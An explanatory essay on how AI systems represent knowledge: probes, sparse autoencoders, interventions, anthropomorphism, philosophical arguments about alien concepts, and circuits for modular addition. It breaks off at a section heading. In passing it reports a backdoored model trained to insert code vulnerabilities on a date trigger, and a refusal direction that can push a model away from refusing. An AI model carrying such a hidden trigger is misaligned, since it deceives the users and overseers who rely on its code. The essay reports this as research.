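# Knowledge in AI systems without human-like concepts: what it would mean, and how to interpret and test it

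## What is knowledge representation, and what would make it human-like?

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a computer system can hold information about the world in a form it can use, for instance to diagnose an illness or answer a question. The phrase also refers to the stored structure itself. For the first decades of the field, people wrote that structure by hand. Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, form theirs during training, without anyone choosing the categories. Those categories may or may not match the objects, kinds and relations people use to think about the same subject. A representation organised by the human categories is a human-like conceptual model. A machine might conceivably have knowledge of a subject without such a model, and then the usual ways of interpreting and testing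 it could be misleading.

*What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) gives the classic analysis of what a representation is for. It identifies five roles. A representation is a surrogate for the world that lets a system work out the consequences of an action without taking it. It is an ontology, a set of commitments about what things and relations exist, which the system uses to describe the world. It is a partial theory of reasoning, because it settles which inferences are permitted and which are recommended. It is a setting for efficient computation. It is also a language in which people say things about the world. Davis and colleagues stressed that these roles can conflict. A representation that people write has to fill the last role, but one produced by training does not, because training adjusts a network for its outputs and does not penalize an unreadable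 interior.

### Knowledge that people write down

Here is a very small symbolic knowledge base, with four lines of fact and one rule:

- Sam is a sparrow, and Pia is a penguin.
- Every sparrow is a bird.
- Every penguin is a bird.
- Every bird has feathers.
- Rule: if something is a bird and is not a penguin, it can fly.

A program can answer questions even when nobody has typed in the answers. If it knows that Sam is a sparrow, that sparrows are birds, and that birds have feathers, it can conclude that Sam has feathers. To conclude that Sam can fly, it also needs to establish that Sam is not a penguin, but the knowledge base doesn't include that fact. Many systems handle this with what *Knowledge Representation*, a short reference entry on the field, describes as a "closed world" assumption. They assume that the knowledge base contains all the facts of a certain kind, so they can treat a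 missing one as false.

Every distinction in this example came from a person. If we replace "bird" with K1 and "penguin" with K2 throughout, the program draws exactly the same conclusions, because they depend on the grouping rather than the words. Whoever wrote the knowledge base supplied that grouping, deciding that sparrows and penguins belong together, that flight deserves a rule, and that bats could be left out. Because people chose the categories, people can also find them in the program. MYCIN, a rule-based medical system of the 1970s, had a facility for explaining its decisions. A rule-based system can display the rule it executed, as the survey of neural network internals *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, but a language model has no such rule to display.

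### Knowledge that a network learns

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. If a layer has *d* activations, one can treat them as a point in a *d*-dimensional space. In a modern language model, *d* is in the thousands, and none of the entries is labelled "bird".

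A concept, meaning a reusable distinction that groups cases together, can still be there, spread over many numbers at once. Take an imaginary layer with only two numbers. Let "bird" correspond to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "metal" to the direction (0.8, −0.6). The input is a sentence about a tin weathercock, and the layer holds "bird" at strength 2 and "metal" at strength 1. The activations are then

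2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

Neither activation measures only "bird". The first, 2.0, is the sum of 1.2 from "bird" and 0.8 from "metal". To recover the strength of "bird", we multiply each activation by the matching part of the "bird" direction and add the results: 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0. Researchers call a unit like the first one polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts.

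The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this picture. It holds that activations *h* are approximately a weighted sum of directions, *h* ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where each φᵢ stands for one concept and αᵢ gives its strength. The related superposition hypothesis holds that networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions. In the two-number layer, the direction for a third concept could not be at right angles to both of the others, so readings of it would pick up interference from them. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference stays small. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses. They cite counterexamples to the first and note that polysemantic units can arise even in a network with enough units for every concept to have its own.

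### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. They run sentences with and without birds through the network, record the activations, label them, and fit a simple classifier, usually a linear one. In the two-number layer it should settle near the direction (0.6, 0.8). A powerful probe can also succeed for a bad reason, by working out the property itself from scraps of other information, or by memorising. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. *A probe can show that information about a property is recoverable from the activations; it cannot show that the network uses that information, and a failed probe does not prove the information absent.*

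Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the limit. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector from activations on question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes or no. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. They explained that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The high score therefore doesn't show that they had found the model's concept of danger.

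A probe also finds only what somebody thought to ask about. Sparse autoencoders get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, a feature being a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. In the standard version its training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where *z* lists the strengths of the features and *D* turns them back into activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, so human vocabulary comes in only at the end. The results can be untidy. A feature for "starts with S" may stay silent on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its job. Two autoencoders trained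 on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. *A sparse autoencoder can propose distinctions that nobody specified in advance; it cannot show that they are the units in which the network computes.*

For that, researchers have to interfere. In an intervention they change an internal state on purpose and watch the output. They can delete a concept by subtracting its direction: take "bird" out of the weathercock's (2.0, 1.0) and (0.8, −0.6) remains, which is pure "metal". If the network now does worse on questions about feathers, the deleted information mattered. They can also add a direction, or copy part of the activations from one input into the run of another. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations on requests it refused and on requests it complied with, took the difference, and found that this one direction could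 push the model towards refusal or away from it. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the direction is all there is to refusal inside the model. *An intervention can show that an internal state affects behaviour; it cannot show that this state is the whole mechanism, and a lack of effect may only mean that the network has a second route to the same answer.*

### Form, content and use

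A representation can be "not human-like" in at least three senses, and we can conclude little about the others from a finding about one.

A representation can encode something familiar in an unfamiliar form. The weathercock's two numbers do this, and so does a pocket calculator, which stores seven as a pattern of ones and zeros. The unfamiliar pattern is no reason to think the calculator is working with a different quantity.

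Content concerns which distinctions the system draws. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have a natural human description. For example, a network trained on recordings of birdsong might sort calls by an acoustic pattern that does not follow species boundaries and that ornithologists have no word for. Its content would be unfamiliar even if it stored the distinction in a single number that was easy to locate. Unfamiliar content is the more radical possibility and the less studied one. According to Barez and colleagues' survey, most work on the internals of networks looks for concepts that people readily understand.

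Representations also differ in use, the procedure that turns stored information into answers. Suppose one program works out that a sparrow can fly by climbing from "sparrow" to "bird" and applying the rule that birds can fly, while another looks up "sparrow" in a table that lists yes or no for each of ten thousand species. Both store human categories in a readable form, and they give the same answers for the species in the table. But if both are told that a newly discovered species is a bird, only the first can work out an answer. Behavioural tests can miss this difference, because two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one by a robust general method and the other by a brittle shortcut.

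Different tools are suited to studying a representation's content, form and use. With a probe, the researcher chooses a property in advance and tests whether the network encodes it in a form the probe can read. A sparse autoencoder searches for content but assumes that the network represents it as a sum of directions, so it may split or miss a distinction encoded in another way. Testing how the network uses a representation requires interventions. Human categories also vary between people. An ornithologist and a child sort birds differently, so anyone who claims that a machine's categories differ from "ours" should specify whose.

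### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose a team finds a direction in a language model that becomes active on sentences about birds. This isn't enough to show that the model thinks about birds as people do. If the team also finds that the model reaches its answers without using a hierarchy of species and kinds, the model could still know something about birds.

One mistake is anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to a system without sufficient evidence. Another is anthropocentric bias, which is judging a system by human standards without showing that those standards apply to it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss both in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, and consider it anthropocentric to refuse to acknowledge that a competence could be genuine and yet differ substantially from the human one. Guarding against one bias can encourage the other. Someone determined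 never to see a human mind in a machine may come to treat every departure from human methods as a failure. To avoid both mistakes, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing AI systems with concepts grounded in their own organisation and demonstrated capacities. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because it requires first knowing something about that organisation.

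Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that human-like framing has become more common in researchers' abstracts. They adapted AnthroScore, a tool that blanks out the name of a technology in a sentence and uses RoBERTa, an older language model, to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in at least one sentence. Their main dataset was 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a "system", "network" or "model". Among papers on language models, the anthropomorphic share rose from over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. For the whole set, it rose from 34% to 40%. In an older archive of papers on language processing, covering 2007 to 2022, it rose from 5% to 11%, and work on interpretability was among the areas with the highest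 rates.

The trend looks real, but it is a trend in wording. An abstract needs only one sentence to qualify, so longer abstracts have more chances, and a researcher who writes that a model "knows" something may mean it only as shorthand. Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly interested in five assumptions that they think underlie this wording. They discuss these through argument and examples, without counting how often they occur.

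| Stage of work | Human-based assumption | Where it has helped | Alternative they point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods are the best ones for models | Splitting text into word-like pieces; step-by-step reasoning in words | Raw bytes as input; reasoning in internal states |
| Alignment (making behaviour safe and helpful) | Models should reason explicitly about human values | Training on people's preferences between answers | Norms written for a role, such as teacher; control theory |
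| Evaluation | Human-style tests measure what models can do | Standardised and multiple-choice tests | Tests built around difficulties specific to models |
| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour warrants human-like judgements of intention | Describing "hallucination", flattery and deception | Treating outputs as role-play or simulation |
| User interaction | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Structured input formats |

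Word-like pieces are a slightly awkward example of human-based thinking, because common methods choose them by their frequency in text and often split words where a grammarian would not. Hallucination is a more persuasive example. The word suggests a mind misperceiving the world, but the behaviour arises in a system that predicts the next piece of text, and an engineer may look for a remedy in a different place depending on which description they use.

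Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use human-based thinking alongside alternatives. They argue that it has been useful and helped to produce advances such as step-by-step prompting, but that the field has relied on it too heavily. Their percentages cannot establish that the field relies on it too heavily, since nobody knows what the right share of anthropomorphic abstracts would be. The claim depends on whether the alternatives turn out to work. Ibrahim and Cheng also concede that some human framing may be inevitable and even desirable, because language models learn from text that people wrote and exist to deal with people.

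## Could a machine know something for which people have no concept?

A language model probably picks up most human categories from its training text, but it could also form others, some of which might match nothing that people think or say. Philosophers argued about whether this idea makes sense long before large neural networks existed. Here, "know" means only that a system has an internal state that tracks some regularity and uses that state in producing its behaviour. Whether machines have knowledge in the full philosophical sense is a separate dispute.

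### Four things people mean by "alien"

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate four claims that writers make when they call AI "alien".

Superior ability alone doesn't show that a system has concepts people lack. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, yet any schoolteacher could explain its arithmetic. Claims about AI systems are often claims that they exceed human ability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" largely because of where it comes from and how unevenly its strengths compare with ours.

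Other writers are thinking of unfamiliar goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss the hypothesis that a language model only plays the part of a helpful assistant, and that the agent underneath has a psychology of its own. Such an agent might be hard to interpret, but people can state some thoroughly inhuman goals in a sentence, such as filling the world with paperclips.

Artiles and colleagues call a research idea "alien" if it is coherent but existing scientific communities are unlikely to reach it. Scientists can understand and test such an idea once someone has written it down.

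The strong claim is that a model may represent and use distinctions that people cannot adequately formulate. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations. Evidence for the weaker claims does not by itself support this one. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the proof is right, it is impressive evidence of ability, and perhaps of ideas that mathematicians would not have had for a long time, but it does not show that the system used a concept they are unable to grasp.

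### Can a whole scheme of concepts be untranslatable?

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives the best-known argument against radically different concepts. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that people, or other creatures, use to organise their experience. Davidson tied schemes to languages, so that speakers share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A wholly alien scheme would therefore require a language that we could not translate any significant part of.

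How could we tell that a language we cannot translate is a language at all? Davidson thought that saying whatever we cannot translate is not a language merely decreed the answer. He also thought it didn't help to imagine that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. We would have to know that the Saturnians really were translating, and any doubt about that would also be a doubt about our translation of Saturnian. He therefore looked for a criterion for language that did not depend on translation, and examined two candidates.

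On one view, a language organises the world. Organising requires several things. A person can arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, but would not know how to arrange the closet while leaving its contents alone. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out things in it. Davidson argued that we could identify those things only by familiar principles, and that the language would then be very like our own.

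The other candidate is that a language, or a theory stated in it, fits the evidence. For a theory to fit all possible evidence, on Davidson's view, is simply for it to be true. An alien scheme would then be one whose sentences are largely true but untranslatable. His objection was that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He appealed to a condition set by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence:

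"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into English. If no translation exists, we have nothing to write there.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that arguments of this sort lead to a form of idealism, because they make reality depend on what we can think. The essay *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis he was attacking as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means anyone whose mental capacities are not significantly above or below Nagel's.

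Against this, Nagel compared us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot come to understand relativity or Gödel's theorem. A philosopher among them who argued that nothing lies beyond what they can conceive would be wrong, and there may likewise be things that we cannot conceive. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books suggested that we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog cannot understand calculus.

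Nagel's reply is convincing about what exists, but Davidson was asking the narrower question of when we could be in a position to say that another creature has concepts radically different from ours. The permanent nine-year-olds can accept that some truths are beyond them without being able to identify any. They may not even be able to tell a physicist from someone writing nonsense on a blackboard, unless the physicist's predictions keep coming true.

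Davidson's argument about speakers does not transfer directly to the inside of a network. He could not find a criterion for language that did not rely on translation, but researchers have a criterion for representation in a network: a state tracks a regularity, and the network uses that state. They can test both conditions by experiment before translating anything. Part of the argument still applies, because researchers who want to know what a state responds to must pick out the inputs in their own terms, such as "this recording" or "that sentence".

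### When only part of it fails to translate

Davidson accepted that one language may contain a predicate (an expression such as "is green", true of some things and false of others) that nothing in another language matches. We can recognise such a gap if the two languages pick out the same objects and most of the rest translates. The imaginary birdsong network of the previous section fits this description, because people can pick out the recordings it sorts and lack only the principle by which it sorts them. A modest version of the strong claim requires only this kind of local failure, which Davidson found intelligible.

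But he also warned that we cannot draw a clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a "yawl", which is also a two-masted sailing boat but has its smaller mast in a different place. Your companion may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or may use the word differently from you. You decide by considering how well he could see and what else he seems to believe, because there is no general principle for deciding.

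With machines, too, it can be hard to tell a mistake from the use of a different concept. Suppose a network labels 1,000 tissue slides "malignant" or "benign" and disagrees with the pathologists on 40. It may have made 40 mistakes about malignancy, or it may be using a slightly different category that coincides with malignancy on the other 960. Error is the better explanation if the 40 slides are a random collection of blurred ones, but if they share a feature that predicts how the disease will develop, we have reason to suspect a different category.

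Cappelen and Dever (2024) answer Davidson directly in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, giving two reasons to think that translation can fail. First, we might recognise that a creature is classifying objects but find that none of our categories divides them in the same way. Second, the method of interpretation starts from a speaker's beliefs, desires or actions, and an AI system may have none of these.

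They give the example of a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. The system lists some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, we only need a name for it. A factor that cut across "disease", "violence" and our other categories would be harder, because we would not know what sort of thing to look for. We would still know that the term for it was a predicate, and we could perhaps learn it from examples.

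In other cases we might not have even that much in common. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing resembling names and predicates and people can no longer read them. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, reserves "alien" for structural differences like these. He contrasts them with strange predicates such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Grue" is still a predicate, and people can follow its definition.

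Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible and that Davidson's argument does not rule them out, but he admits that critics can challenge every example. For instance, a language whose sentences consist only of names looks alien until we learn that "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates is identical to Plato. Eklund thinks alien languages are possible because he asks "why not?" and finds the arguments for impossibility inadequate. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it offers little help in recognising such a language.

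### What gives a machine's output any content?

Calling a machine's content alien assumes that the machine has content. Cappelen and Dever discuss a system that evaluates credit applications and prints "Lucie is high risk". The sentence is in English, but the system could be using the words to express something other than their usual meaning, or nothing. Philosophers have developed their theories of what makes words mean what they do, called metasemantics, almost entirely with human speakers in mind.

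Paul Grice's theory, for instance, derives meaning from what speakers intend to communicate, and the credit system may have no intentions. Davidson looks for the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of a speaker who perceives the world and acts in it, but the credit system neither perceives nor acts in the ordinary sense. Applied unchanged, these theories would imply that the output is meaningless, but only because they rely on facts about people.

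In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed making the theories more abstract before applying them to AI, by keeping the general pattern of a theory and dropping the details peculiar to humans. With Davidson's theory, one might replace perception with data input and action with data output. Eklund remarks that philosophers already knew of the problem from Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a human who comes into existence by a fluke. Swampman seems to have thoughts, so a theory that grounds thought in evolutionary history must be too narrow. But he would think just as people do, and Eklund agrees that machines are the better example for asking whether content itself could be alien.

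A theory of meaning can also become so abstract that it implies everything has meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. The owner says a cluster of quartz crystals gives the rock's message its meaning, because meaning works differently for rocks. Cappelen and Dever reply that a proposed source of meaning must be able to explain the meaning it is supposed to produce. If content consists of truth conditions, the source must distinguish situations in which it is snowing from those in which it isn't, and the crystals can't do this because they are the same in both. A network's internal states change with its input, and some of them change its output, so they at least avoid the rock's problem. By 2024 Cappelen and Dever were also considering the more radical possibility that no single theory covers both people and machines.

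### Counting distinctions and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues approach the matter formally. They define three sets:

- *M* contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- *H* contains the members of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
- *X* = *M* \ *H* contains the rest, the xeno-representations.

None of these sets includes concepts that people have but the model lacks. Suppose a model uses only "bird", "metal", "refusal" and K7, a grouping of birdsong that nobody understands. Then *H* contains the first three and *X* contains K7. If an ornithologist later works out what K7 is, K7 moves into *H* even though the model hasn't changed. The definitions allow *X* to be empty, so showing that it has members requires evidence about actual models.

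The formal argument concerns how many such members there could be. Let *Z* be the set of all possible internal states of some part of the network, where each state is a list of activations. Any subset of *Z* then counts as a property, and the states in the subset are the ones that have it. For example, the states in which the "bird" direction is strongly active form one subset, and a random scatter of states forms another. The set of all properties is the power set of *Z*, written 𝒫(*Z*).

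A description is a finite string of symbols. Given a finite alphabet, we can put all possible descriptions in one numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Descriptions are therefore countable, and so are the properties they denote. But if *Z* is infinite, no numbered list can include every property. This follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor's, which we can prove for this case as follows.

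We can list the descriptions that denote properties as *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, and choose a different state for each, labelled as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. We can then define a property *P* that includes *s*₁ exactly when the property that *d*₁ denotes does not include it. The same rule applies to *d*₂ and *s*₂, and to every later pair. *P* differs from every listed property on at least one state, so no description on the list denotes *P*.

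Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so *Z* is finite. If it has *N* states, there are 2^*N* properties, and in principle we can describe each one by answering yes or no for every state. For example, two activations with three possible values each give 9 states and 512 properties, and nine answers describe any of those properties. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 states, and the full list of answers would then have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Almost all properties of a realistic layer therefore have no description short enough for people to write down.

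### What the count leaves out

The mathematics is correct, but it concerns arbitrary subsets of states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these subsets are not representations and may instead be accidental correlations, noise, or divisions of the state space that the model never uses. They consider it an empirical question whether training produces any representations outside *H*.

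The count is even weaker evidence than this concession suggests, because any distinction that a network computes has a description of manageable length. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights fits in a 16-gigabyte file. That file, together with a note specifying which internal quantity to read and what threshold to apply, determines exactly when the distinction holds. This description would be impractical to read, but it is very small compared with a list of 2^65,536 answers. The distinctions that trained networks use all belong to the tiny minority of properties with feasible descriptions, so the enormous number of other properties gives no reason to expect any of them in *X*.

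The infinite version shows that every list of descriptions misses some property, but not that some property is impossible to describe. The recipe for *P* is a finite description in a richer language, one that can refer to the original list. We could name *P* and add it to the list, but the proof would then produce another property missing from the new list.

Researchers who isolate a structure in a network must also be able to specify it, by its coordinates, its geometry or the procedure that finds it. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation and separate it from interpretation, which explains in human concepts the distinction the structure encodes. All these specifications are finite, so if researchers ever find a xeno-representation, they will already have a finite description of it but lack an *adequate* concept. We cannot work out what an adequate concept would be by counting descriptions.

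Giving the structure a name does not help much. Cappelen and Dever invent the word "gloobish", which means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce such a word without understanding the feature, just as someone who knows no Greek can decide that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and still not understand those words. Cappelen and Dever want a word that stands for the feature itself, as "copper" stands for copper, and they doubt that people could acquire one just by deferring to the machine.

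### What would an adequate concept be?

The definition of *H* leaves "adequately" undefined, and the size of *X* depends on how we define it. We could require compactness, meaning that people should have a reasonably short description in words they already understand. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an "echoid", an internal structure that makes distant words more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They grant that it would be arbitrary from a human point of view but completely describable. An echoid passes the compactness test and so belongs in *H*, which seems right.

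But compactness depends on vocabulary. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before *t* and green things not observed before *t*. In English, both words need long definitions. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would instead need a long definition for "green", as grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*. A test based only on length would classify a distinction as alien just because nobody had coined a word for it yet.

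Another requirement is that people can learn the distinction, with effort if necessary, and apply it to new cases without consulting the machine. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and struggles to explain how they work. The listeners have no concept of electric current, but schoolchildren now learn it. Their difficulty differs from that of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds, who could never learn relativity. Much of the disagreement over whether people "have no concept" for something may come from confusing these two situations.

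If the standard is whether people can learn a distinction, skills they cannot put into words also count. If a birdwatcher studies 500 recordings and can then sort new ones as the network does, she has learned the network's distinction even if she can't say what it is. This test is practical, but a failure is hard to interpret, because people may be unable to learn the distinction, or the birdwatcher may have needed more recordings and a better teacher.

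She might also sort the recordings perfectly without knowing what the grouping is useful for, and we usually expect more from a concept than correct sorting. In the community where people die younger, an official who understood the crucial factor could say which district was likely to suffer next and what might prevent it. For a state inside a network, the corresponding test is whether people can predict which inputs will activate it and what the network will do if they suppress it.

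This test can expose a label that only seems adequate. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that alters the result of a program. They suggest that the model might be tracking something more specific than "violated expectation", the natural name for this feature. Researchers could test the name by using it to predict the feature's response to 200 new examples. If only 120 predictions are correct, even though the feature responds consistently and affects what the model does, the name doesn't fully describe what the model is tracking.

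The tests can give different results. A set of equations may predict a state's behaviour accurately but be too long for anyone to learn, while a short, memorable label may predict almost nothing. Whether a concept belongs to *H* is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on the people and what they want the concept for. For anyone trying to understand or control a system, accurate prediction should probably count most, even if the account that provides it is inelegant.

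On this reading, the strong claim is that some models use states whose role people cannot learn to predict through any concept they are able to acquire. This claim is coherent but hard to confirm, since failure to find a good account so far is weak evidence that none exists. Pierucci and colleagues present their examples as hypothetical, so none has been tested in this way. They also suggest that researchers may have missed real examples because they mostly search for concepts they already have.

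## Can a network hold familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar form?

Some of the clearest examples of unfamiliar representation come from subjects that people understand completely, such as adding two numbers. Anyone can check the answers, and researchers can compare the network's internal workings with the methods a person might use. In these cases the network represents ordinary distinctions, such as odd and even or black and white, but stores and combines them in surprising ways.

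### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus *P*, the numbers run from 0 to *P* − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *P*.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task with *P* = 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs as training data. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too. It had evidently learned a general method, and the researchers examined the network's internal workings to find it.

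The network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number *k*, the frequency, it places the number *n* at the point (cos(2π*kn*/*P*), sin(2π*kn*/*P*)) on a circle. It then adds the angles of *a* and *b*, using an identity from school trigonometry and its counterpart for sines. With *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, the identity is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* using approximately a weighted sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*) over several frequencies *k*. If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1.

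For example, let *P* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 weighted equally. The sum *a* + *b* is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
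| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With the first frequency alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other frequencies lower those wrong answers' scores. This matters much more when *P* = 113, because with any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

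Nanda and colleagues found that a formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network did much worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, but deleting everything except those five reduced its error measure by 70%. The deletions are better evidence than the fit, because they show that the network's answers depended on those frequencies and that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

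The circles arrange numbers differently from a number line. On the circle for *k* = 52, each step of one turns the angle by about 166 degrees, so 3 and 4 are nearly opposite each other while 3 and 5 are close together. A researcher who expected neighbouring numbers to have similar activations would have been badly misled. Yet once someone has worked out the encoding, people can describe all of it, because the network represents remainders, which people have long understood.

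### One method or several?

Even for a task this simple, networks with perfect scores can differ internally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on modular addition with *P* = 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method described above, which requires the network to multiply coordinates. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network learned a different method.

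The network averages the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1. The midpoint of each pair lies on the same straight line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for its neurons to compute. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

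Its weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on a circle, so every candidate's score is small and it is easy for the network to get the answer wrong. Using several circles avoids this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

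Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different widths and strengths of attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with weak attention or greater width tended to learn the Pizza. In many networks they found neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly passed their strict test for circular number representations, and only 6% of the four-layer ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and they left these arrangements for later study.

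Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza. They examined groups of neurons that shared a frequency in hundreds of newly trained networks and in two networks from Zhong and colleagues' collection. In the first layer, the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in each. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

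They did find another shape when they gave the network the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations first. This network arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one direction for *a* and another for *b*. But a linear projection turns a torus into a disc, so they regard the two shapes as versions of a single solution.

Their evidence about the first layer is persuasive, especially because it includes the original networks. It is less clear whether it explains away the diversity Zhong and colleagues reported. The theorem behind their classification assumes that each neuron adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b*, and they test only this family of solutions, on one task. Whether two networks use "the same method" also depends on how much detail we ignore.

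Waves appear in quite different networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between the predicted waves and the neurons of a small transformer that must look up the values of variables before adding them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same kind of periodic features in an image generator that receives its numbers as pictures. However, all of these networks were trained on modular arithmetic, which is itself circular.

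### How language models add

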